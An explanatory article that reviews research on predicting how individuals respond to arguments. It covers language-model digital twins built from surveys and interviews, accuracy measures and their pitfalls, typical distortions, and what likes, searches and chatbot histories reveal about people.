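# Predicting how a particular person will respond to an argument: data, models and the limits of accuracy

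## What it means to predict a response to an argument

Predicting a person's response to an argument means estimating, before they hear it, what they will think or say afterwards. Salespeople, lawyers and political campaigners do this from experience. Researchers in political science, psychology, marketing and computer science try to do it with models. They gather data about people, such as survey answers, interviews or records of past debates, and test whether a model given this data can predict what the same people say next. A learned human model is any model fitted to human data that outputs the probable responses of a person or group. The target person is the individual whose response the model has to predict.

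Most recent work relies on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large amounts of text, and a researcher can instruct one to answer as a particular kind of person would. How well this works depends heavily on what the model predicts and how the researcher measures accuracy, so similar accuracy figures can mean very different things.

### A short history

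Researchers predicted opinions from background facts long before language models existed. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) cites American voting research from the 1960s that linked race, religion and education to political views. Psychographic prediction added personality and values. Hirsh and colleagues showed in 2012 that a message could be more persuasive when it suited the reader's personality traits, and Durmus and Cardie found in 2018 that information about the readers of a debate improved predictions of which arguments would persuade them. Whether political campaigns gain much from tailoring messages this way remained in dispute.

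Language models brought a different method. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took thousands of respondents to American surveys, wrote a short first-person backstory for each (ideology, party, race, sex, income, age), and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answer as that respondent. The result, which they called a silicon sample, reproduced many of the patterns that tie opinions to demographic groups, but Argyle and colleagues warned that this did not imply the model could simulate a specific individual. Others soon tried to simulate individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and built a digital twin of each one. A digital twin is a language model that is given a record of a real person and told to answer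 as that person would. Simile, a startup based on this work, has since raised $100 million. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on twins of a different group of people, who had each answered more than 500 questions. These projects mostly asked the twins for opinions, traits and choices. The main tests of whether a model can predict who will change their mind date from 2026.

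### Four things that get called prediction

Suppose a nurse rates her support for a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A campaigner plans to tell her that a basic income would cut paperwork. He might want to predict four separate things about her response.

He might want to predict her standing opinion, which is the 40 she would give before hearing any argument. He might want to predict her belief change, which is the number she gives after the argument minus the number she gave before. He might also want to know which of several arguments would move her most, such as the one about paperwork or one about child poverty. And he might want to predict the words or reasons she would reply with, so that he can prepare an answer.

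A person's party, religion and views on other policies help a model predict her existing opinion of, say, a basic income, but they are not records of how she reacts to an argument. Belief changes are also mostly small or zero, so a model can predict her opinion *after* an argument fairly well by repeating her opinion from before. Rescala and colleagues used data from a debating website whose users stated which side they agreed with before and after a debate, and who had argued more convincingly. If a user agreed with the same side throughout, the "after" prediction of any model that guessed that side is counted as correct, although no persuasion took place.

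One experiment measured three of these targets, or something close to them, in the same people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 British participants to rate their stance on three topics, read three Reddit comments on each topic, rate their stance again and rank the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant, using a profile of the participant's demographics and personality.

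When the models also received the participant's own first rating, five of the six showed no systematic lean in their predictions of the second. When they had to guess the first rating from the profile, all six failed, and their predictions of the second rating failed too. Even with the true first rating in hand, their rankings of the comments had essentially no relation to the participants' rankings: the rank correlations, which run from -1 to 1, lay between -0.04 and 0.02. So a model can land near people's final stance on average and have no idea which comment they found convincing. (A ranking of this kind is only a stand-in for which argument would move someone most, since a person can find a comment convincing and not budge.)

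When predicting a reply, it is easy to mistake plausible words for the right ones. In one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 and human respondents listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and evaluators who did not know the source judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human. That is good evidence that the model's words could have come from somebody with the given background. Predicting the words this nurse would use is a much stricter test, and even a correct prediction would not show how much her belief changed. She may raise the predicted objection and still shift a little, or say "good point" and stay at 40.

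### The effect of an argument on one person

Belief change is easy to record, but it is not quite the same as the argument's effect. Say the nurse moves from 40 to 48 after hearing about paperwork. If the campaigner had made no argument and just asked her again, she might have answered 45, because she had thought more about the matter or because people can place themselves only roughly on a 100-point scale. In that case, the argument caused 3 of the 8 points of change.

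Statisticians write this as a difference between two potential outcomes. Let Y(argument) be what a person would believe after hearing the argument, and Y(no argument) what the same person would believe at the same moment without it. Then

individual effect = Y(argument) − Y(no argument)

which for the nurse is 48 − 45 = 3. In reality she either hears the argument or she does not, so nobody ever observes both terms for her, a difficulty that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

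The individual effect has parts, and they matter for choosing between arguments. Some arguments are better than others for nearly everyone. Some people are easier to move than others, whatever the argument. What remains is the person-by-argument difference, the part of the effect that is specific to this person hearing this argument:

individual effect = average effect of the argument + the person's general persuadability + person-by-argument difference

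General persuadability here means how much more or less arguments move a person than they move the average person. Suppose the paperwork argument moves people by 4 points on average and the child poverty argument by 2, and the nurse is 1 point more persuadable than average. The campaigner would expect effects of 5 and 3 on her and would talk about paperwork. If the true effects on her are 3 and 5, her person-by-argument differences are −2 and +2, and he has picked the wrong argument. If such differences were always zero, the same argument would be best for everybody, and knowing the individual would not help the campaigner choose it.

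### Averages, groups and individuals

A prediction can concern a whole population, a subgroup or one person. The first two are much easier because individual errors cancel, so a model that might suit a simulation of public opinion can be a poor choice for predicting a particular person. Of the six models Pohl and colleagues tested, GPT-5-Mini came closest to the participants' average final stance, missing it by about 0.01 on a five-point scale. But for the typical individual it was off by 0.82 of a point, the second-worst result of the six.

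Giving a model information about a group can improve its predictions, sometimes a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the instructions raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. But group information alone allows only limited accuracy about individual members. If 60% of nurses oppose a basic income, a model that has perfect knowledge of nurses as a group but no knowledge of them as individuals will predict "oppose" for each of them and be wrong about four in ten. Conversely, Park and colleagues point out that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much people differ from each other, which distorts the picture of the population.

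### Measures of accuracy

The simplest score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the same option as the person. It means little unless it is compared with the modal-answer baseline and test-retest agreement. The modal-answer baseline is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone, which requires no knowledge of any individual. Test-retest agreement is how often people repeat their own answers when a researcher asks again later. For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, Park and colleagues put random guessing at 35%, the modal-answer baseline at 59.3% and test-retest agreement after two weeks at 79.5%. Knowledge of the individual could therefore add about 20 percentage points to the baseline. Simulations that had only demographic facts scored 60.4%, about one point above the baseline.

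Many papers divide a model's accuracy by test-retest agreement and report the ratio. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for instance, lists one set of twins at 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark. The ratio is a reasonable way to allow for people's inconsistency, but it makes weak models look better than they are. On the General Social Survey figures above, always giving the most common answer yields a ratio of 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%.

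For answers on a numerical scale, exact matches are too strict, and researchers often use distance accuracy:

distance accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale)

The mean absolute error is the average gap between prediction and answer, ignoring its direction. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the scale runs from 1 to 7, so its range is 6. If the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 and distance accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Wrong predictions can therefore score high. If answers are spread evenly over a scale, always guessing the midpoint scores 0.75. Across the outcomes Peng and colleagues studied, random answers scored 0.629, a language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and the full digital twins scored 0.748.

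Correlation across people measures how well the predictions for one question rank people relative to each other, from -1 (exactly backwards) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in line). Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from distance accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model with more data predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so their distance accuracy is identical, but only the model with more data identifies who feels less in control. Correlation ignores constant errors, so predictions that are a point too high for everyone can still correlate perfectly with the actual ratings.

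Some studies instead compute a correlation across questions for one person, which is usually much higher because some questions draw high answers from nearly everyone and others draw low ones. Suppose three questions have average answers of 2, 4 and 6, and one person answers 3, 4 and 7. A model that predicts the averages for everyone correlates at 0.96 with this person's answers, but it has no correlation across people because its predictions are the same for each of them. Correlation across people is the relevant measure for predicting who will respond to an argument.

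Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person changed their mind. It takes the observed agreement between prediction and fact and discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used replies from a Reddit forum whose users mark the ones that changed their view. They chose the replies so that exactly half had succeeded, which made chance agreement 50%. The best of their eight models was right 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178.

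### An example with 100 people

Suppose 100 people hear an argument. On a scale from 0 to 100, thirty of them move 10 points in its favour and seventy do not move. A model that predicts nobody will move misses all thirty who did, but its average error is 3 points per person (30 × 10 / 100), so its distance accuracy is 1 − 3/100 = 0.97. It also predicts 70% of responses exactly, which is the modal-answer baseline, the score from always predicting the most common response.

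Two other models provide a comparison. One predicts a 3-point change for everyone, which is the correct average. The other is meant to identify the individuals who will move. It predicts a 10-point move for 40 people, and 20 of them do move.

| Prediction | Exact matches | Distance accuracy | Correlation across people | Cohen's kappa (moved or not) | Average change predicted (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
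| No change for anyone | 70% | 0.97 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points for everyone | 0% | 0.958 | none | 0 | 3 |
| 10 points for 40 people, right about 20 | 70% | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 4 |

The model that can tell individuals apart scores the same as the one that predicts nothing on exact matches and distance accuracy. This ability shows up only in the correlation and kappa. A campaign planning a mass mailing would want the model with the correct average, but that model has the worst distance accuracy of the three.

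Even correlation across people is misleading if the researcher compares predicted and actual beliefs *after* the argument, rather than predicted and actual *changes*, as in the table. Suppose the model starts with everyone's standing opinion, those opinions vary widely (a standard deviation of 25 points, say), and the thirty people who move are scattered among them at random. A model that predicts no change for anyone would then reach a correlation of about 0.98.

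## Predicting a person's opinions from surveys and interviews

A researcher can test a prediction of somebody's standing opinion just by asking the question and comparing the answers, which makes opinions the easiest of the campaigner's four targets to study. Two large projects have studied them in detail. Park and colleagues found that digital twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues found that twins built from hundreds of each person's answers were hardly more accurate than a model given a few demographic facts. The two teams asked their twins very different questions, so both findings are probably right even though they seem to conflict.

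### Building a digital twin

Researchers usually build a digital twin without training a model. They take an existing language model and put everything specific to the person into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In a typical case, described in *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 American adults in four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total, and published the results as a dataset called Twin-2K-500. The roughly 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and classic experiments on biased judgment.

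To make a twin, the researchers turned a person's answers into a plain list of questions, answer options and choices. They held back the answers to 88 questions and put the rest of the list in the prompt, with an instruction to answer as this person would. Then they asked the model the 88 questions and scored its answers against the person's real ones. In the last round, they asked the people the same 88 questions again to see how consistent their answers were. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 72% when the researchers changed the model, the instructions or the format of the list.

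The prompt must not contain answers to the questions used for scoring. Otherwise a high score shows only that the model can look things up. This is harder to guarantee with a long interview than with a questionnaire. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 possible pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer had asked, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, which left 150 for scoring. If they had kept the 27, the twins built from interviews would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

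Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself, by training it further on other people's records paired with their answers to the question of interest. The model learns how people with a certain kind of record tend to answer that question, and the researcher then tests it on people whose answers were not in the training data. This method requires that hundreds of people have already been asked the question. A campaigner with a new argument has no such answers unless he pays for a pilot study, but he can put any question he likes to a twin that needs only a prompt.

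### Twins with a two-hour interview

Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer that read out scripted questions and made up its own follow-ups. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing programme of in-depth interviews, and covered people's life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played some games for money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They received $60 for the first round.

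The first version of the paper, from 2024, became known for the claim that the twins were 85% accurate. That figure was their accuracy divided by test-retest agreement. A revised version from autumn 2026 reports plain accuracy and uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the revised version's results on the General Social Survey. The last column shows what share of the gap between the modal-answer baseline and test-retest agreement each method closes.

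| Information about the person | Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | none | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | prompt | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | prompt | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | prompt | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | prompt | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | prompt | 72.8% | 67% |
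| Demographics | fine-tuning | 62.2% | 14% |
| Interview and survey answers | fine-tuning | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | none | 79.5% | 100% |

A short self-description was even less useful than the demographic facts (age, race, gender, party and ideology), which suggests that a few personal details don't help much unless they relate to the questions. An interview and a set of survey answers were equally useful, and using both added about three points, so they must contain partly different information. Interviews were better for predicting answers about work, family background, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes.

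The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download and train. Park and colleagues divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other four. With the interviews and surveys, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%, even though it had learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions. Other people's answers seem to help mainly when the model also has a detailed record of the target person to match them with.

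### What the interview contributes

Some of the interview's value comes from the fact that it sometimes contains the answers to survey questions. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which more or less answers the question of whether that person has a supervisor at work. To see how common this was, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants against each of the 150 survey questions. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For questions about political attitudes and votes, these figures were only 2% and 26%.

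Interview twins were about 5 points more accurate than twins with only demographics even on questions the transcript did not clearly answer, so lookup and obvious inference do not account for the whole improvement. Park and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why. This remaining gain matters for predicting reactions to arguments, since people rarely say what they think of an argument before they hear it.

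A much shorter interview would give nearly the same accuracy. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it. These tests were exploratory, and the first may slightly overstate the accuracy of short interviews, because a random fifth of a two-hour conversation still touches on many topics, while a real 24-minute interview might cover only a few.

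The twins were slightly less accurate at predicting later answers. The accuracy figures in the table are based on answers that people gave in the same round as their interview and surveys. Against answers given two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for twins with both records, by 1.6 points for twins with only survey answers, and by 0.9 points for twins with only the interview. Survey records probably partly reflect how the person happened to be answering questions that day.

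The sample was limited to Americans who had signed up for an online panel, and only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Three of the researchers co-founded the startup Simile, though they collected the data before the company existed. The interviews are not public for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins and check them.

### Personality and games for money

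Park and colleagues also predicted the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Before predicting a trait, they removed all the person's answers about it from the prompt. The predictions of twins with both records correlated at 0.86 with people's actual scores, compared with 0.73 for twins with only demographics and 0.95 for people's own retest.

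The 0.73, from a model with hardly any information about the person, is a correlation across the five traits within one person. This kind of correlation tends to be high anyway, so the average error is more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic twins were off by 0.65 of a point, the same error as predicting the sample average for everyone. Twins with both records were off by 0.47, and people's own scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30. The detailed records therefore removed about half of the error that could reasonably be removed.

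The records did not improve predictions in the economic games. In one game, a participant received $5 and decided how to split it with a stranger. Others measured trust and willingness to pay into a common pot. With all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both records had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21, so the choices were not random. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, which does not help distinguish one person from another.

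No participant had told the interviewer how they would play such a game, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out the values people express and how they understand themselves, but may not show how people act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This matters to a campaigner who wants a donation and not just agreement.

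### The Columbia mega-study

In the first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, Toubia and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for participants answering the same questions again. They did not test a model given only demographics, so it was unclear how much the several hundred other answers had contributed.

Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 mostly at Columbia University, did check. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same people back, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, opinions of algorithms that screen job applicants and interest in a particular job. One of the 19 concerned attitude change. The researchers then gave the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) with about 128,000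 characters of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. They published the results in *Science Advances* in 2026.

The twins were given several hundred of each person's answers about personality, reasoning and preferences. On average, their predictions were not measurably closer to the person's actual answers than those the same model made from only 14 demographic facts. Distance accuracy was 0.748 for the twins and 0.746 with demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

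The detailed record was more useful for ranking people. Correlation across people averaged 0.197 for the full twins, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no personal information. (The last figure is above zero only because some studies showed people different versions of the questions, and the model's answers varied with the version.) The improvement over demographics is real, but 0.197 is still a weak correlation. Its square is about 0.04, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people on a typical question.

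The twins ranked people more accurately on questions about reasoning, personality and technology. They did worse on political questions and on questions where one answer makes a person look good, both of which come up often in political persuasion.

### Five kinds of distortion

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the errors. They call the first insufficient individuation, which means that the twins resembled each other too much. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no personal information.

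Varying less than people's real answers is a serious fault in a simulated opinion poll, but less clearly one in predictions about a single person. When a person's record contains little information about a question, the prediction with the smallest expected error is close to the average, so even ideal predictions would vary less than the real answers.

Another distortion is stereotyping, where the model relies on a person's demographic group even though it has much more specific information. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the model given only demographics (a distance of 0.132) than to the person's own answers.

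Park and colleagues repeated both tests on their own twins, using the General Social Survey questions. Twins given only demographics had the same problem, matching a model with no personal information on 75% of answers and the actual person on 61%. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched the person on 73% of answers and the generic model on 64%. In the stereotyping test, twins given only a self-written paragraph leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 percentage points, while twins given both records leaned towards the person by 3.6 points.

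So both distortions can be avoided, although 3.6 points is a narrow margin. The twins' opinions also remain somewhat stereotyped. Attitudes correlated with political ideology at 0.26 on average among the real participants, compared with 0.57 among the twins with demographics and 0.38 among the twins with both records. If the nurse from the earlier example were a conservative, her twin would be too likely to hold the typical conservative view on every issue, and it would miss the issues where she disagrees with other conservatives. Those may well be the issues where a campaigner has the best chance of persuading her.

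Representation bias means the twins are better at predicting some groups than others. In the mega-study they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The model may not cause all of this difference, because people who answer less consistently are harder for anyone to predict. Park and colleagues found a gap of 5.2 percentage points between the political groups their best twins predicted most and least accurately, and the groups differed just as much in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

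The twins in the mega-study also had ideological biases. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more support for regulation of fees and surcharges, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less objection to targeted advertising than their humans' answers did. In a more openly political example from Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of participants supported deporting more people who were in the country illegally, but 26% of the twins gave that answer. The newer twins in the study by Park and colleagues showed almost no lean to either side, so this distortion seems to depend a good deal on the model and the record.

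The last distortion, hyper-rationality, is the hardest to correct. The twins' answers show too much knowledge and too few mistakes. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins answered correctly, compared with about 10% of the people. They also described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. Although the vaccine halves the risk, about 45% of the people refused it, compared with only 4% of the twins.

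Where the twins did reproduce a human bias, they may have been repeating the research literature. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they get if they don't choose. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous version of the experiment but none in a newly designed one. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' twins made choices too close to the ones that earn the most money, and neither interviews nor survey answers reduced this error. Fine-tuning made the model too generous instead.

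Hyper-rationality could be a particular problem for predicting reactions to arguments. If an argument depends on a fact that the model already has and the person does not, the twin may respond as if the fact were familiar, when it would surprise the person. A twin might also reject a bad argument that persuades people.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies may disagree because they used different measures. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, while Peng and colleagues used distance accuracy, which gives good and mediocre models similar scores. The early version of the interview study also reported high correlations calculated across questions, which cannot be compared with the mega-study's correlations across people.

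But the difference remains when the measures are similar. The personality errors reported by Park and colleagues correspond to a distance accuracy of 0.838 for twins with demographics and 0.883 for twins with both records. That is an improvement of 0.045, compared with 0.002 in the mega-study. The revised paper also gives a polychoric correlation of 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers. This statistic is normally calculated for one question across people, and treats the answer options as ranges on a continuous scale. It tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between 0.2 and 0.64.

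A better language model is another possible explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues ran their twins on both Opus 5.5 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Opus 5.5 was more accurate with every kind of record, but the advantage of a detailed record over demographics was almost the same, at 12.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. None achieved a correlation across people above 0.232, which GPT-4.1 reached with a setting that makes its answers less random. Opus 5.5 might do better on the mega-study's questions, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

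The novelty of the questions could also matter. The General Social Survey has run since 1972, and language models' training data certainly includes many of its questions and published results, whereas most of the mega-study's questions were new. Familiarity with a survey's questions and results helps a model estimate what Americans think on average, and the two versions of the default experiment show how it can make a model seem more skilled than it is. But this familiarity should also help twins given only demographics, and those twins scored barely above the modal-answer baseline.

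Gradient-boosted decision trees give a stronger reason to doubt this explanation, because they had no published research to draw on. This standard statistical technique predicts a person's answer by repeatedly sorting people according to their other answers. Park and colleagues trained the trees only on the participants' own data. With demographics and survey answers, the trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as the 72.8% of the best prompted twins, so the information needed to predict these opinions was in the survey answers themselves.

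Peng and colleagues did the same kind of test on 106 of their outcomes and got a very different result. They trained a separate tree model for each outcome, using the full records of up to 650 people and those people's answers to the question, but the correlation across people stayed below 0.29. The language model's twins did quite well by comparison. They were given no one's answers to the new questions, yet ranked people about as well as a tree model trained on 180 people. Apparently, either the records contained little that could predict the answers, or people's answers were too erratic for any record to predict.

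The remaining explanation, how similar the record is to the question, fits the evidence best. The General Social Survey contains groups of similar questions, and Park and colleagues removed from the prompt only the questions they were asking at that moment. A twin predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong could therefore use the person's answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds. Twin-2K-500 consists largely of personality scales and reasoning tests, but the mega-study used it to predict things like reactions to hiring algorithms. It included people's party and ideology but few of their opinions on particular policies, which may be why the twins did poorly on politics.

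Within each study, a person's record also helped more when it was close to the question. In the interview study, the interviews had the biggest advantage over survey answers on the questions that the most participants had already answered in conversation. They had no advantage in the economic games, where the transcripts contained almost nothing relevant. In the mega-study, the correlation across people between predicted and actual feelings of lacking control rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, which contains long questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Peng and colleagues chose this example for its unusually sharp contrast, but it shows that the same twins can rank people well when the record is close to the question.

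A person's answers can help predict their other answers even when the topics don't match exactly. In the personality test, the twins improved even though the researchers had removed every answer about the trait being predicted. But relevant answers are more useful than a long record. Twenty of the nurse's answers about welfare, taxes and work would probably predict her opinion of a basic income better than several hundred about her personality.

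## Other data about a person: online traces, messages and past reactions

Few people will answer twenty questions about welfare and taxes for a campaigner who wants to change their minds. Most people do leave other records, such as the pages they like, the videos they watch, the posts they write and the questions they type into a chatbot. These records cost little to collect and cover far more people than any survey, but hardly any of them show how someone responded to an argument.

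### Likes, searches and viewing histories

The classic studies used Facebook likes. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict facts that the volunteers had reported separately. Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time (this is not the same as labelling 85% of people correctly). Two years later Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar model with people who knew the volunteers. The model's estimates of personality traits correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for the estimates of friends, relatives and colleagues. With ten likes the model was more accurate than a work colleague, but it needed about 300 to be more accurate than a spouse.

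Knowing someone's personality helps only a little in predicting their reaction to an argument. Suppose agreeable people respond slightly better to the argument about child poverty, with a correlation of 0.2 between agreeableness and response. If likes are useful only for estimating agreeableness, a prediction made from them will correlate with the response at about 0.56 × 0.2, or 0.11.

Searches and viewing histories reveal different things. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian users, who also filled in a survey about themselves. An open model, Llama 3.3, guessed the survey answers from each type of history separately. The table gives its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model puts fewer people in the wrong category and misses fewer of those who belong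 in each one.

| What the model guessed | ChatGPT messages | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

A person's vote was the hardest attribute to guess from three of the four histories, and it is the one closest to what a political campaigner wants to know. The videos people watched were the least informative record for five of the six attributes, probably because people watch a lot of what a platform shows them.

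Profiles made from such traces also tend to lose a person's less typical interests. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the age, gender and ten likes of each of 1,000 Facebook users, plus a 20-line summary of their posts, and had it choose which of two other pages the user would prefer. The user followed both pages, so neither choice was wrong, but across 50 such choices the model's picks covered a narrower range of topics than random picks from the same pairs. The same narrowing appeared when 348 people chose films, books and podcasts and a model chose for them from a summary of their ChatGPT history. A model that always takes the most likely option will keep choosing the nurse's main interests and leave out the unusual ones, even if an unusual one is what would make her receptive to a particular argument.

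### A person's own writing

Posts, emails and messages ought to be more useful than likes because they contain reasons and worries as well as tastes, but the measured link between writing style and personality is weak. One long-established method counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which these categories explained about 5% of the variation in personality scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22.

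Language models can use the meaning of a text instead of word counts, but they have not clearly done better with ordinary posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text did not reliably help. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. These models are old by now, so newer ones may well do better.

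In the same study, when the researchers replaced the posts with the person's real trait scores, GPT-4 turned the scores into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could play a person with a known personality, but had more difficulty working out the personality from what the person had written.

Personality is no easier to infer from spoken conversation if nobody asks the right questions. When the best model in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) estimated how reserved people were, its estimates correlated at only 0.05 with their own ratings. For a tendency to find fault with others, the best correlation was 0.17. By contrast, in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) reached an average correlation of 0.44 with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw out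 relevant information. A campaigner whose chatbot can question the nurse is therefore probably better placed than one who has only her old posts.

Researchers have also used posts to predict opinions and replies directly. Berjawi (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, built digital twins of social network users and followed their opinions over time in data on COVID-19 and the 2020 American election. He reports that the error for individuals was less than half that of the best traditional mathematical model. This result is encouraging for forecasting opinions, but we learn little from it about who will be persuaded. Schwager, Münker and colleagues, in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, propose a stricter test in which a model writes the comment a particular user would leave under a post and the researchers compare it with the real one.

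### Conversations with AI assistants

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Zaman and Garimella also studied the complete ChatGPT histories of a larger group, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In the raw data, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work and education, habits, or state of mind. Only 1.5% of those disclosures were about political views, which is about one in 200 of all messages. A campaigner with the nurse's chat history would learn a lot about her work but perhaps nothing about her politics.

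The researchers then removed the messages in which people described themselves outright and had Llama 3.3 guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country (compared with 0.26 for always guessing the largest group), 0.76 for gender (0.52) and 0.51 for age group (0.23). For most people whose gender or country the model got right, a twentieth of their message history was enough.

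Many of the guesses rested on stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. As a result, it classified nearly half of the women as men and did not correctly place any user aged 45 or over. Survey-based twins also stereotype people by their demographics, but here the demographic facts themselves can be wrong. If a twin wrongly classifies the nurse as a young man, it will then make further mistakes about what young men think.

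Chat logs contain some information about personality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 users and trained a small language model to sort people into three categories for each trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases. Its highest accuracy was 61%, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three categories were equally common. The model did better with longer histories, unlike the models Di Cursi and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Cögendez and colleagues trained their model on the task, while Di Cursi and colleagues only prompted theirs.

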